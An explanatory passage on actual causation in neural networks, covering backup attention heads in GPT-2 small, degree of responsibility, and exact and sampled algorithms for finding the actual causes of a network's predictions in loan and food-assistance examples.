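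Crediting a dormant backup makes sense for predicting what will happen after damage. Anyone trying to disable a behaviour needs to know about its backups, because removing the main heads may not be enough. Gong and colleagues took the known circuit for GPT-2 small's name task and added the heads that CoAx had selected, and a measure of the circuit's incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. That is a good reason to include the backups in a description of the model's capabilities, but it doesn't make them causes of its actual output.

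Degree of responsibility can reflect the presence of a backup without giving the backup any credit. If we rule out the state where Billy throws and misses, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Chockler and Halpern say that the measure reflects, to some extent, whether there were other potential causes. Suzy's lower score is a sign that something else could have broken the bottle. A complete attribution method can't do this, because if the main heads get only half the credit, the other half has to go to the backup.

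Real backup heads are less clear-cut because they are not fully dormant. The eight backups in GPT-2 small, as a group, already raise the correct name's lead while the main heads are working, so they help cause the lead's actual size. It is less clear that they help cause the answer itself. After Gong and colleagues removed all three main heads and all eight backups, the correct name still led by an average of 1.27 points. If the effect is that the correct name leads on average, even all eleven heads together fail the but-for test.

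### Computing actual causes directly

Some researchers skip attribution and search for the causes themselves. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* uses Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause. Its method requires a trained network and a causal model of the network's inputs, which must all be yes-or-no variables. In its worked example, a network estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. The network gives one applicant a score of 0.66, and the bank treats scores of 0.5 or more as high risk. The algorithm then finds the causes of that high-risk rating.

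1. Go through sets of variables from smallest to largest, and skip any set that contains a cause already found.
2. Flip the variables in the set. Leave it undecided whether each of the others stays frozen at its actual value or responds to the change.
3. Calculate a lower and an upper limit for the network's output that cover all these undecided possibilities at once.
4. If the rating stays the same throughout that range, reject all the possibilities together. If the rating changes throughout, the set is a cause.
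5. If the range includes both ratings, decide one variable each way and repeat the calculation for both halves.

The applicant's high expenses are a cause, because flipping that variable lowers the score to 0.41. Negative cashflow is a separate cause, but only if the algorithm also holds "unsecured exposure" at its actual value, so a simple but-for test would have missed it.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* proves that this procedure finds every minimal cause. The search is difficult because each variable can be part of the candidate cause, frozen, or free to respond, which gives about 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. With 28 variables there are about 23 trillion combinations, and the algorithm finished every test of that size within the three-minute limit, with a median of 34.5 seconds. At 30 variables a third of the runs hit the limit,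 and at 34 all of them did. A brute-force search could handle only 20 variables. Increasing the network from 96 neurons to 8,160 had little effect on the running time.

The paper also applies the method to a network that flags households in the US food assistance programme SNAP for review of possible benefit errors. The median flagged household had 23 minimal causes. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median to 50, and 14.9 percent of the causes found that way were spurious according to the causal model. Even the correct list is long, which helps explain why a single score for each input is appealing.

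Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, TrAC, instead works backwards from the outcome that didn't happen. It calculates every combination of values that would have led to that outcome, then checks which interventions could have produced one of them. In the bottle example, it correctly returns Suzy's throw and her rock's hit as the two causes. TrAC also finds every actual cause and isn't limited to yes-or-no variables, but they tested it on random yes-or-no models and showed it to be practical for up to 15 variables.

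*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* samples many sets of frozen variables, rather than searching exhaustively for one that reveals a dependence, and averages the results into a graded score. Under certain conditions, a candidate's exact score is positive if and only if the candidate is an actual cause. The method correctly ranks Alice's gender above her credit, but reverses the order if it freezes nothing. It can handle larger models than exact search, though sampling may miss a cause that only a rare combination of frozen variables would reveal. It also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise.

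None of this yet solves the problem of networks A and B. The method used for loans and food assistance treats the network as a fixed function from inputs to output, so it would identify the two inputs as a joint cause in both networks. Elimelech and colleagues report that work on image classifiers also uses causal models with only inputs and an outcome, and they adopt this structure for their self-driving car. Such a model has no variable for a route that is shut off inside the network.

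TrAC could in principle use a network's components as its variables, but even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations. A researcher could limit the search to the few dozen components with the highest attribution scores. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* proposes something similar as future work, using gradients to choose candidates and an exact search to check them. But this could leave out saturated or redundant components whose gradients are near zero.
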